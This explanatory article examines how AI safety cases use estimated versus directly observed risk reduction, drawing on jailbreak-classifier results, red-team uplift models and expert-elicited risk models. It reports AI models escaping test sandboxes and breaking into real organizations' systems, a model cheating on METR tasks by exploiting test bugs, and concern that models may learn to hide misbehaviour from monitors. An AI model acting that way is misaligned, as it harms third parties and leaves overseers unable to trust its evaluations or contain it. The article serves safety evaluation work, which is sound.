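# Estimated and Directly Observed Risk Reduction as Evidence in AI Safety Cases

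## Safety cases and the two kinds of evidence that risk has fallen

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear, railway and petrochemical operators write safety cases to get permission to operate, and since about 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have started to adopt the practice. Many safety cases for AI depend on the claim that a safeguard lowers risk, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a monitor that alerts staff when a system misbehaves.

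A developer can use two kinds of evidence to support a claim that a safeguard has reduced risk. It can build a risk model, meaning a calculation of how harm would come about, and work out how much the safeguard changes the result. This gives an *estimated risk reduction*, which developers usually state as a factor ("misuse risk falls threefold"). Or it can count the actual harm with and without the safeguard and compare the two, which gives a *directly observed risk reduction*. Both can be reported as the same sort of number, so a reader who sees only the number cannot tell them apart.

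### What goes into a safety case

Safety engineers usually divide a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this scheme. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, a data set or some other record that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. Most writers also include the scope, the conditions under which the claim holds.

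For an AI example, take a company that wants to offer a chat model to anyone who opens a free online account. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch what the company might write. The claim is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried, because it stays below a list of capability limits. The evidence includes test results, a report from outside experts who attacked the system, and a record of how specialists chose the limits. The scope covers who has access, what monitoring is in place, and how much the model may improve before the company has to write a new safety case. (The sketch is only an illustration, and Buhl and her co-authors do not say that a case like this would be good enough.)

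This is an "inability" argument, and it stops working once a model is capable enough to be dangerous. The company then has to support the same claim with a different argument, that the model could help someone cause a disaster but a filter catches nearly all the requests that matter. The evidence is now about the filter, and the whole case depends on how the company infers from the number of test requests caught that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 in 10 million.

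The UK first introduced safety cases formally for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance had mostly meant following design rules, and critics argued that rules gave companies little reason to look for hazards themselves. AI developers have a similar reason to be interested in safety cases, since nobody can yet write rules that would reliably make a frontier model safe. Inability arguments also stop holding as models become more capable. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, expected in 2024 that more capable models would need different arguments and evidence, and noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written versions of the safety case idea into their policies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards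 safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and by November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the company's new processes.

The use of safety cases has spread, but it is not settled whether they make anything safer. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics say these cases give a false sense of assurance. An argument can be well organized but rest on weak evidence, and the organization makes that weakness harder to notice.

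### Baseline, reduction factor and residual risk

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

R = p × h

where p is the probability of the harm over some period and h is its size, in deaths or dollars or whatever unit fits. An event with a 1 in 10 chance per year of killing 1,000 people carries a risk of 100 expected deaths a year.

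To say that risk has fallen, someone has to say what it has fallen from. That starting level is the baseline. It can mean the risk without the safeguard, or the risk in a world where the AI system does not exist at all, and these can be very different numbers. For judging a safeguard the first is the relevant one. Call it R₀, and call the risk with the safeguard in place R₁. Then:

- the reduction factor is k = R₀ / R₁
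- the residual risk, which is what remains, is R₁ = R₀ / k
- the absolute reduction is R₀ − R₁ = R₀ × (1 − 1/k)

People often quote the reduction factor, but it is of little use on its own. Suppose two systems could each cause an event that kills 1,000 people, and each has a safeguard that makes the event 10 times less likely.

| | Baseline of 1 in 10 a year | Baseline of 1 in 10 million a year |
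|---|---|---|
| Chance per year with the safeguard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Expected deaths per year without it | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Expected deaths per year with it | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Absolute reduction in expected deaths per year | 90 | 0.00009 |

Both developers could truthfully report a tenfold reduction in risk. In the left-hand column, the safeguard reduces risk by a very large absolute amount, but the system is still extremely unsafe. Its residual risk is 100,000 times the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and the developer would need to cut the original risk by a factor of more than a million to get under that limit. In the right-hand column, the safeguard reduces risk very little in absolute terms, but the system started exactly at the limit and is now comfortably below it.

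Engineers in older industries tend to assess the risk first, derive from it a target called a safety integrity level, and then work out what reduction factor the protective equipment must deliver. As Feakins and colleagues describe it, whoever is responsible for the system must then decide whether to accept the residual risk or spend more to reduce it. That person can't make this decision from a reduction factor without a baseline. They also give an example from AI. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that a training method cut "scheming" (an AI system covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. This reduction of more than tenfold is in how often the behavior occurs. The result does not include the probability, before or after training, that the behavior leads to a disaster.

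Multiplying probability by harm also fails to show risk reduction if human extinction is treated as infinitely bad. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite risk, which stays infinite even if the probability falls by a factor of 10. Feakins and colleagues raise this problem and point to the UK's usual way around it, which is to require that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, the operator keeps adding protections until the cost of the next one is grossly out of proportion to the gain.

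### A scale of directness

Evidence that a safeguard works varies in how directly it relates to the harm. The table lists the kinds of evidence from most to least direct.

| Kind of evidence | An example for AI | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Counted harm | Break-ins or injuries, counted with the safeguard and in a comparison group without it | Whether the comparison group shows what would otherwise have happened |
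| Precursor events | An AI model escapes a test environment and no disaster follows | How often such an event turns into the disaster |
| Proxy measures | The share of test attacks that get past a filter | Whether real attackers resemble the test, and whether stopping a request stops the harm |
| A risk model fed with measurements | A measured block rate, carried through a calculation of how an attack unfolds | Whether the calculation has the right steps, on top of the gaps in each measurement |
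| A risk model fed with expert judgement | Specialists' guesses at the probability of each step | Nearly everything |

Most evidence about catastrophic AI risk is in the lower rows because the catastrophes have not happened. Lee and colleagues describe the field as working largely ahead of harm, with severity "inferred rather than observed". They sort evidence by how people produce it, into seven families that include field data, comparisons, expert opinion and models. This classification is useful for other purposes but does not closely track distance from harm. For example, it ranks both a laboratory test and a trial that counts injuries as "empirical". Buhl and colleagues come closer to the idea of a scale. They accept that early safety cases will use stand-ins for risk, such as capability thresholds, and they want the field to move toward measuring risk directly.

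The boundary between adjacent rows is not always clear. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. These incidents are precursor events if the safety case makes a claim about mass-casualty attacks, but counted harm if it claims that the company's models do not break into other people's computers.

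Proxy measures are the easiest row of the table to misclassify. "The filter stops 95% of test attacks" reports a count, but "the filter cuts risk twentyfold" also assumes that risk falls in exact proportion to the share of test attacks that succeed. That assumption is a very short risk model. Writing it down, perhaps with a few more realistic steps, doesn't make the evidence less direct, although it appears to move the evidence one row down the table, from measurement to calculation. The twentyfold claim already depended on a calculation that the developer hadn't made explicit.

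Even the evidence in the top row depends on assumptions. Suppose a company records 40 cases of serious misuse in the year before it installs a filter and 10 in the year after. Both counts are observed, but the reduction due to the filter is the difference between the 10 and the number of cases there would have been that year without it, which nobody recorded. Cases might have fallen anyway, for example because misusers moved to a competitor's model or the police arrested a gang. The company would have much stronger evidence if it switched the filter on for a random half of its accounts and used the other half to estimate the missing number. This still assumes, for instance, that people whom the filter blocks do not open second accounts that are in the unfiltered half.

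So I would not draw a sharp line between observation and estimation.

Estimated and directly observed risk reduction differ in degree, according to how many unmeasured steps separate the data from the claim. A randomized comparison of harm leaves one or two steps unmeasured, usually small ones. A filter test leaves several, and a set of expert guesses leaves almost all of them. The count is only a rough guide, since one shaky assumption can weaken the claim more than three solid ones, but the developer has to list the steps to count them.

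### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

Whether evidence is estimated or directly observed does not depend on whether it is expressed in numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues largely in words, claiming for example that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" or that some hidden flaw is "very unlikely". These are estimates, and they would still be estimates if Anthropic replaced each phrase with a percentage. An engineer's written account of how a model got out of its test environment may contain no statistics and still be a direct observation of a precursor event.

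Developers can estimate risk reduction or observe it directly both before and after release, so timing does not distinguish the two kinds of evidence either. Drug companies count deaths and side effects in trials before a drug goes on sale. Much of what an AI developer can watch after release, meanwhile, is still a proxy for harm. Buhl and colleagues recommend that a developer who has estimated the success rate of a refusal technique should track its real success rate in use, which is good advice, but a refusal rate in live traffic is not a count of harm. Feakins and colleagues, who have a separate complaint about timing, think that AI safety cases concentrate too much on the moment of release, when the developer reports that its tests found nothing wrong, and neglect the decisions made throughout design and training. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of how engineers built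 it, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the case. Whether or not they are right about AI, design decisions vary in how much direct evidence supports them, and some have hardly any.

Finally, the distinction between estimated and directly observed risk reduction is different from the distinction between probabilistic and deterministic evidence. According to Lee and colleagues, safety cases for traditional machinery lean on deterministic evidence, such as design verification and formal proofs, which work because the same input always produces the same output. A trial that compares injury rates in two groups is statistical, but it is about as direct as evidence can be. A proof that a system cannot do something holds only if its assumptions match the real system, and nobody observes harm or its absence while writing it. A sealed test environment, for example, is supposed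 to make escape impossible, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of one through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI now says that it should not rely on such barriers alone.

### A classifier that cut successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%

Probably the best-known figure for an AI safeguard comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers are separate programs that screen user inputs and model answers and block harmful material, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic wanted them to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer questions its safeguards should block. It worried most about universal jailbreaks, where a single approach works across a whole set of forbidden questions. In its test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts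 from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic generated 10,000 attack prompts synthetically and ran them automatically against two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack success rate was 86% on one version and 4.4% on the other, a reduction by a factor of about 20. These prompts are a proxy for human attackers, though people sometimes repeat the result as if it came from human attackers. With that many prompts, the sampling error on the 4.4% is only about 0.4 percentage points either way, so chance is not a serious reason to doubt the result.

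The better worry is that the percentages count an answer as a "success" if it looks sufficiently complete to a grader. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper that accompanied the announcement, includes grading instructions under which an answer passes if it covers enough of the topics on a list. This doesn't establish whether the answer would help anyone build anything. For that, developers use models of "uplift", which estimate how much an AI system adds to an attacker's chances.

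A reduction factor can depend heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per attacker. The 4.4% is a rate per attempt, and a determined attacker makes many attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 attacks of this quality would get at least one through about 90% of the time with the classifiers and almost always without them, so the factor of 20 would shrink to about 1.1. Attempts are surely not independent, since a filter that stops one attack tends to stop similar ones, so this calculation is too pessimistic.

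In Anthropic's first test with people, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants attempted more than 300,000 conversations with an updated system. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier for attackers than real use would be, because an automatic grader gave them immediate feedback and the company did not fix weaknesses as they appeared.

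Later results look better still. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours of testing turned up one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand queries, and no universal jailbreak. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 4.4%, because it counts distinct serious vulnerabilities per query during a search, while the 4.4% is the share of deliberately strong prompts that worked. Anthropic also found that some jailbreaks make the model less capable, lowering its score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. A successful attack may therefore be less useful to an attacker than the success rate suggests, but the drop varied a lot between attacks, and an attacker would look for the ones with the smallest drop.

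Outside testers give a mixed picture. AISI reported in its Frontier AI Trends Report that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes that increase as a rise from minutes to several hours, which is another reason to report the baseline alongside the relative figure. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented techniques against each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reported no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 on Grok 4.5. This does not contradict AISI's finding, because FAR.AI used a deliberately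 basic set of attacks and calls its standard a floor. The differences between models also reveal another unmeasured step, because an attacker blocked by one company's filter can take the same request to another company's model. In that case, even a very high block rate may prevent very little harm.

The classifier result is a direct observation that these classifiers stopped most of these attacks, but the claim that the risk of a chemical attack fell by a factor of 20 is an estimate with rather little support.

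### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three time horizons

A measurement can also involve more judgement than it seems to. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried in June to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the time a human would need for tasks that the AI system completes half the time, not how long the system itself runs.

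GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the task had ruled out. METR therefore had to decide what a cheating attempt counts as:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
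| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though both come from the same model on the same tasks. The first confidence interval does not include this spread, because it covers only the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen a scoring rule. That choice affects how alarming the model looks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks.

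None of the treatments is obviously correct. A model that cheats on a long task may be unable to do it honestly, or may just have found a quicker way. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it is not a neutral choice. METR concluded that none of the three numbers is a robust measurement.

METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be sound, and METR was open about how it reached it. But an expert reading of other people's measurements and a trend line ranks lower on the scale than the measurement METR had planned. Even a clean time horizon would have been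 a proxy, because it measures skill at software tasks. A safety case would use it to argue that the baseline risk is low, with no safeguard involved.

### A year without incidents

Suppose a developer reports that its model has been in public use for a year with the safeguards on, and that no catastrophe has occurred. The developer has counted the harm, as in the top row of the table, but has not compared it with the harm from an unprotected system. Even if the unprotected system had a 1 in 10 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, nine years in ten would pass without one. For rarer events, a year without a catastrophe provides even less information.

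A count of zero incidents also depends on whether anyone looked for them. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing old test transcripts, and it began that review only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. A month earlier, a safety case could have cited a clean record, but only because nobody had done the review. More generally, AISI says that a failure to find problems is worth trusting only if there are positive reasons to think the search would have found them, such as a testing team with enough skill and a real incentive to succeed.

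Observed risk reduction is also harder to interpret for AI systems because they may be able to hide their misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was overt and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it, since this suggested that the monitoring would catch worse misbehavior. It added that it could become more worried if future models show much less of this behavior, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A falling incident count could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it is more evasive. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

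## How an estimated risk reduction is calculated

A developer usually has to calculate how much its safeguards reduce the risk of a catastrophe. It starts from something it can measure, such as how long testers need to get past a filter, and estimates how much harm people would suffer with and without the filter.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) goes through one such calculation from start to finish. It describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help an amateur cause large-scale harm. Because the assistant has this ability, the company can't use an inability argument and has to show that its safeguards keep the risk below some threshold.

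### The uplift model

The central quantity in Clymer and colleagues' model is time. Someone who wants to cause a disaster will work on it for only so many weeks before giving up. An AI assistant without safeguards shortens the work, so more people finish it. Safeguards lengthen the work again, because the attacker has to spend time finding ways around them. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count something as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

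The developer works out the yearly risk in three situations: with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with an assistant that has safeguards. The formula is the same each time. Yearly risk is the number of attempts per year, times the damage per success, times the average chance that an attempt succeeds:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts, D is the damage, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to persist. The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how common each length of attempt is.

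Only p(t) differs between the three situations. Call it pₙ(t) with no assistant, p₀(t) with an unprotected one and p₁(t) with safeguards, and label the risks Rₙ, R₀ and R₁ to match. (The paper prints p₀ in its formula for Rₙ. This must be a slip, since it would make the risk with no assistant equal to the risk with an unprotected one.) The model's output is the uplift that remains with the safeguards on:

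U = R₁ − Rₙ

The developer does not estimate p₁(t) from scratch. It takes the curve for the unprotected assistant and adds a delay:

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of dangerous requests the assistant has answered, Q is the number a novice completes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for those requests. Suppose a novice could get 60 answers from the unprotected assistant in 30 days, and evading the safeguards adds 20 days. On day 50, the novice has the same 60 answers, and therefore the same chance of success, as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards.

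### What the red team measures

To find E(r), the developer pays a red team, a group of testers who attack the system. Specialists first write a set of dangerous requests that represent the route to harm. The testers then try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled over time. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer).

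This kind of test avoids one weakness of the 4.4% figure for Anthropic's classifiers, which is that the figure was a rate per attempt. Clymer and colleagues measure how much time an attacker loses, however many attempts the attacker makes.

Some safeguards don't fit into the main test. If the developer kept banning testers' accounts, the testers would spend their time opening new ones. Instead, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. To set that time, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and specialists adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the period of the test.

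The result is useful only if the testers are at least as good as real attackers, and much of the paper is therefore about hiring and paying them. They should have a record of evading safeguards, earn large bonuses for success, and hold no shares in the company. They may attempt the requests in any order, which makes their job easier than a real attacker's. They keep working after release because new jailbreaks will appear.

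### Which inputs are measured

| Input | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year, a | Experts' judgement |
| Damage per success, D | Experts' judgement |
| How long people persist, f(t) | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success with no assistant, pₙ(t) | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant, p₀(t) | Experts' judgement, informed by tests of dangerous capabilities |
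| Requests per day, Q | Experts' judgement, informed by the same tests |
| Time needed to evade safeguards, E(r) | Red-team measurement, then adjusted and extended |

Only the last input comes mainly from measurement, and it is still a proxy, while the other six depend on experts. A developer could truthfully say that its risk estimate uses months of red-team data even if the data covered only one of the seven inputs in the table.

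The model also rests on six assumptions:

1. A novice can succeed only after at least two weeks of work.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and attempts start at an even rate.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time the work takes.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. They just take longer.
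6. Novices want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from extra ones.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these six assumptions are false, but say that developers can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. This is harder for some assumptions than for others. An assistant that makes an attack look easy might attract people who would never have tried, and assuming a fixed number of attempts leaves these people out unless the experts' estimate of that number is high enough to include them. Someone who loses a day to every blocked request would probably stop asking the less useful questions, and would then lose less time than the model implies. The only evidence in the safety case that the assumptions are conservative is "expert assessment".

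### A worked example

Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year, lasting 2.7 months on average. With no assistant, each month of work adds 0.15 percentage points to the chance of success. With an unprotected assistant, each month adds 0.6 points. Safeguards double the time that everything takes, so each month then adds only 0.3 points. (The numbers are illustrative.)

Because the chance of success rises in a straight line, the average chance is the monthly rate times the average length of an attempt. The expected number of successes per year is then:

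- no assistant: 10 × 2.7 × 0.0015 = 0.0405, or about one every 25 years
- unprotected assistant: 10 × 2.7 × 0.006 = 0.162, or about one every 6 years
- assistant with safeguards: 10 × 2.7 × 0.003 = 0.081, or about one every 12 years

The safeguards have halved the total risk and cut the uplift, which is the part of the risk that the assistant adds, by a factor of 3, from 0.1215 to 0.0405 successes a year. Both factors describe the same reduction of 0.081 successes a year. The uplift factor is always larger if some people could succeed without the assistant, so a reader who sees "risk falls threefold" needs to know whether it refers to total risk or uplift.

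The result changes a lot with the red-team measurement:

| Time needed, compared with an unprotected assistant | Expected successes a year | Reduction factor for total risk | Reduction factor for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1⅓ times as long | 0.1215 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 times | 0.081 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 times | 0.054 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 times | 0.0405 | 4 | No uplift left |

If evasion adds only a third to the time, the uplift factor drops from 3 to 1.5. When evasion adds much more time, a modest difference in what the testers achieve separates a factor of 9 from no uplift at all. If the work took five times as long, the formula would give fewer successes than with no assistant, which would be realistic only if novices kept using an assistant that slowed them down. A developer should therefore not let p₁ fall below pₙ.

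The uplift factor also depends on pₙ, which is the experts' guess about a world without the assistant. If they had put it at 0.25 points a month instead of 0.15, the same safeguards would have reduced uplift sevenfold instead of threefold, although they would still prevent 0.081 successes a year. Because a higher pₙ makes the safeguards look better, a developer that wants to be conservative about uplift has to use a low estimate of how much harm people could do unaided.

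The straight line is a simplification too. If the chance of success rose with the square of the time invested, doubling the time required would cut total risk fourfold. Safeguards may also slow some requests more than others. A universal jailbreak might take a month to find and then remove all further delay. If every attempt lasted exactly 2.7 months, an attacker who spent the first month on the jailbreak would have 1.7 months left for useful work, and total risk would fall by a factor of only about 1.6.

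The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of both reduction factors, so a factor is easier to estimate than the risk itself. The company still needs an estimate of the risk for its safety case.

### When a safeguard suddenly fails

Clymer and colleagues also use the model to estimate how quickly a developer has to react to a new attack. They simulate a year or more of attempts that begin at random times, and assume that at some date a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Risk then rises gradually, because novices still need time to exploit the unprotected assistant. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so it stays below the threshold if the developer repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month.

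The one-month limit is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real company would need. The simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is in the news. Clymer and colleagues say the approach works poorly where someone can do serious harm within days or with a handful of requests. They also leave out the argument that a model might make society more resilient and so offset the harm it does.

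### Breaking a scenario into steps

The uplift model represents everything between the first request and the disaster with a single curve. A more detailed risk model breaks that curve into steps and estimates each one. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modeling as two tasks done together: mapping the causal paths from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. An AI model's score on a test of hacking skill is then an input to the calculation, and the output is in units of harm. They think safety cases should use risk models as evidence but cannot replace them, because a safety case doesn't try to map every route to harm.

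Most of them work at SaferAI, a research organization that has built its own version of the method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes this version in general terms, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

The modelers first choose scenarios. Combining the standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives about 560 possibilities, which they narrow down by considering what has happened before, what is plausible, and where AI would help most. The cyber report has nine scenarios. The modelers describe each with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They multiply the four to get the expected damage per year.

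The modelers then split the chance of success into the steps of the attack. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have worked, so the modelers can multiply the probabilities. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into a network, then a 25% chance of running malicious software there, then a 40% chance of reaching the goal, the whole attack succeeds 5% of the time. If the attacker has two independent routes with a 5% chance each, at least one works 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²).

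How finely to split an attack into steps is a matter of judgement. Experts find narrow questions easier, and narrow steps match the tests that AI developers already run. But an expert who answers a broad question, such as whether a state-backed group would get into a given network, can draw on knowledge of how such attempts have turned out, including those that used routes nobody would think to list. Experts who each estimate a narrow step may picture different attacks, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

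The modelers next estimate the baseline, which is the risk if attackers make little or no use of AI. They base it on historical rates and incident reports and have a specialist check the numbers. In one trial, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. He was evidently reading carefully, but this is only weak evidence that the other nine were right.

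### Asking the experts

There is no historical rate for attacks that use a newly released AI system, so the modelers ask experts for estimates through a procedure called expert elicitation. SaferAI follows a version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts study the material and make private estimates, then see each other's answers and discuss them to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. They then revise their own estimates. They don't have to agree, because the organizers combine the final answers mathematically.

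A small pilot shows how this works for a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company was to create and deploy working malware. They told the experts to start from 25%, the figure professional forecasters had given for the group's chance of success without AI. The experts then saw five exercises from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems, in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes on the easiest of the five and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise was the hardest of the five that its AI system could reliably solve. They had 15 minutes per exercise, half of it for studying the problem alone.

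Seven experts answered every question, and the organizers excluded the answers of two experts who had misread what was being asked. The estimated chance of success was 30–35% with the AI systems of the time and 40–65% with a system that could solve the hardest exercises. Because the steps in the scenario are multiplied together, a change in this step changes the total risk by the same factor. If nothing else changed, risk would rise by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 in the second.

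The experts had to assume that the criminals could get full use of the AI system, for example through a jailbreak, so the pilot left out the part of the risk that a safeguard changes. When that part is included, a safeguard again reduces uplift by a different factor than total risk. Suppose AI raises the chance of success on this step from 25% to 35%, and a safeguard keeps 90% of criminal groups from using it. The average chance falls to 26%, because the blocked groups still succeed 25% of the time. The safeguard cuts uplift by a factor of 10, from 10 percentage points to 1, but total risk by a factor of only about 1.35.

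In the full method, experts give a best guess for each parameter at each level of AI ability, along with the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work by people who understand both AI and the type of attack.

For the cyber report, nine experts did this for one scenario. Murray and colleagues found that their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. They also varied more as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. The results are therefore least certain for the systems that matter most. (Whether experts are accurate even when they agree is a separate question.)

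To cover the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play experts with different backgrounds. Its probabilities were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities were often much lower, and it expressed less uncertainty. One human expert then checked its figures for implausible values. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, points out that it is circular to use language models to estimate the dangers of language models. It still doesn't rule this out, because human experts are so scarce.

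### From many guesses to one distribution

Each expert's answers for a parameter become a probability distribution, a curve that is highest around the best guess and fits the expert's stated range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws one value from each curve, multiplies the values through the steps of the scenario, and records the resulting damage. The results show how likely each level of yearly damage is, given the experts' beliefs. To estimate a safeguard's effect, a modeler can run each draw with and without the safeguard, which gives a range of reduction factors instead of a single number.

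The width of that range depends heavily on whether the errors are correlated. Suppose four factors are each typically too high or too low by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4. If one mistake, such as misjudging attackers' skill, pushes all four in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 16.

Modelers can represent such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows point to each event from the factors that affect its probability. Attacker skill, for instance, can affect several steps. SaferAI uses such a network, and Murray and colleagues also draw all the values in a given run from the same expert, which preserves that expert's general optimism or pessimism. But they leave out many links to keep the calculation manageable. For example, their method does not let the number of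 attackers rise when attacks become more likely to succeed, although they expect that it would.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Accounting for dependence takes a lot of work, because somebody has to estimate each link that matters, and five parameters have 10 possible pairwise links while ten have 45. The same problem arises when several safeguards might fail together. An event with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 separate probabilities unless the modeler simplifies. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poor at representing how attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

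Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach, which follows particular attacks, with one that builds the network around a threshold. The threshold is the level of threat at which a government or company has agreed to act, for example by pausing a release, and the network estimates the probability that an AI-enabled threat exceeds it. The network can also include defenses and safeguards. The workshop's participants mostly expected to need several models for different questions. If two models disagree about yearly damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, a developer can still use the ranking to decide where to spend money.

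### What the modelers claim for their numbers

The modelers want to make statements such as "if a system scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion". A regulator could compare that number with a legal limit, as aviation regulators do when they require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A number is also easier to prove wrong than a word like "significant". If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures barely move, the modelers have to revise it.

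The SaferAI papers are less consistent about how far to trust the numbers today. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues believe their treatment of uncertainty lets them make overall claims "with high confidence". In the cyber report from the same month, Murray and colleagues find that the AI systems of the time increased risk in seven of nine scenarios, but recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The more cautious position is easier to defend because only one scenario has uplift estimates from a panel of human experts, and a simulation can't correct for a missing step or a panel's errors.

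Several of the known gaps lower the estimates. In the methodology paper, the modelers set to zero the term for routes to success nobody had thought of. Their ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, which underweights rare, enormous attacks, so they recommend modeling those separately. If testers failed to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system hid them, all the estimates that used those tests would be too low. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A safety case needs an upper bound, although a lower bound can still help a company decide which problem to fix first.

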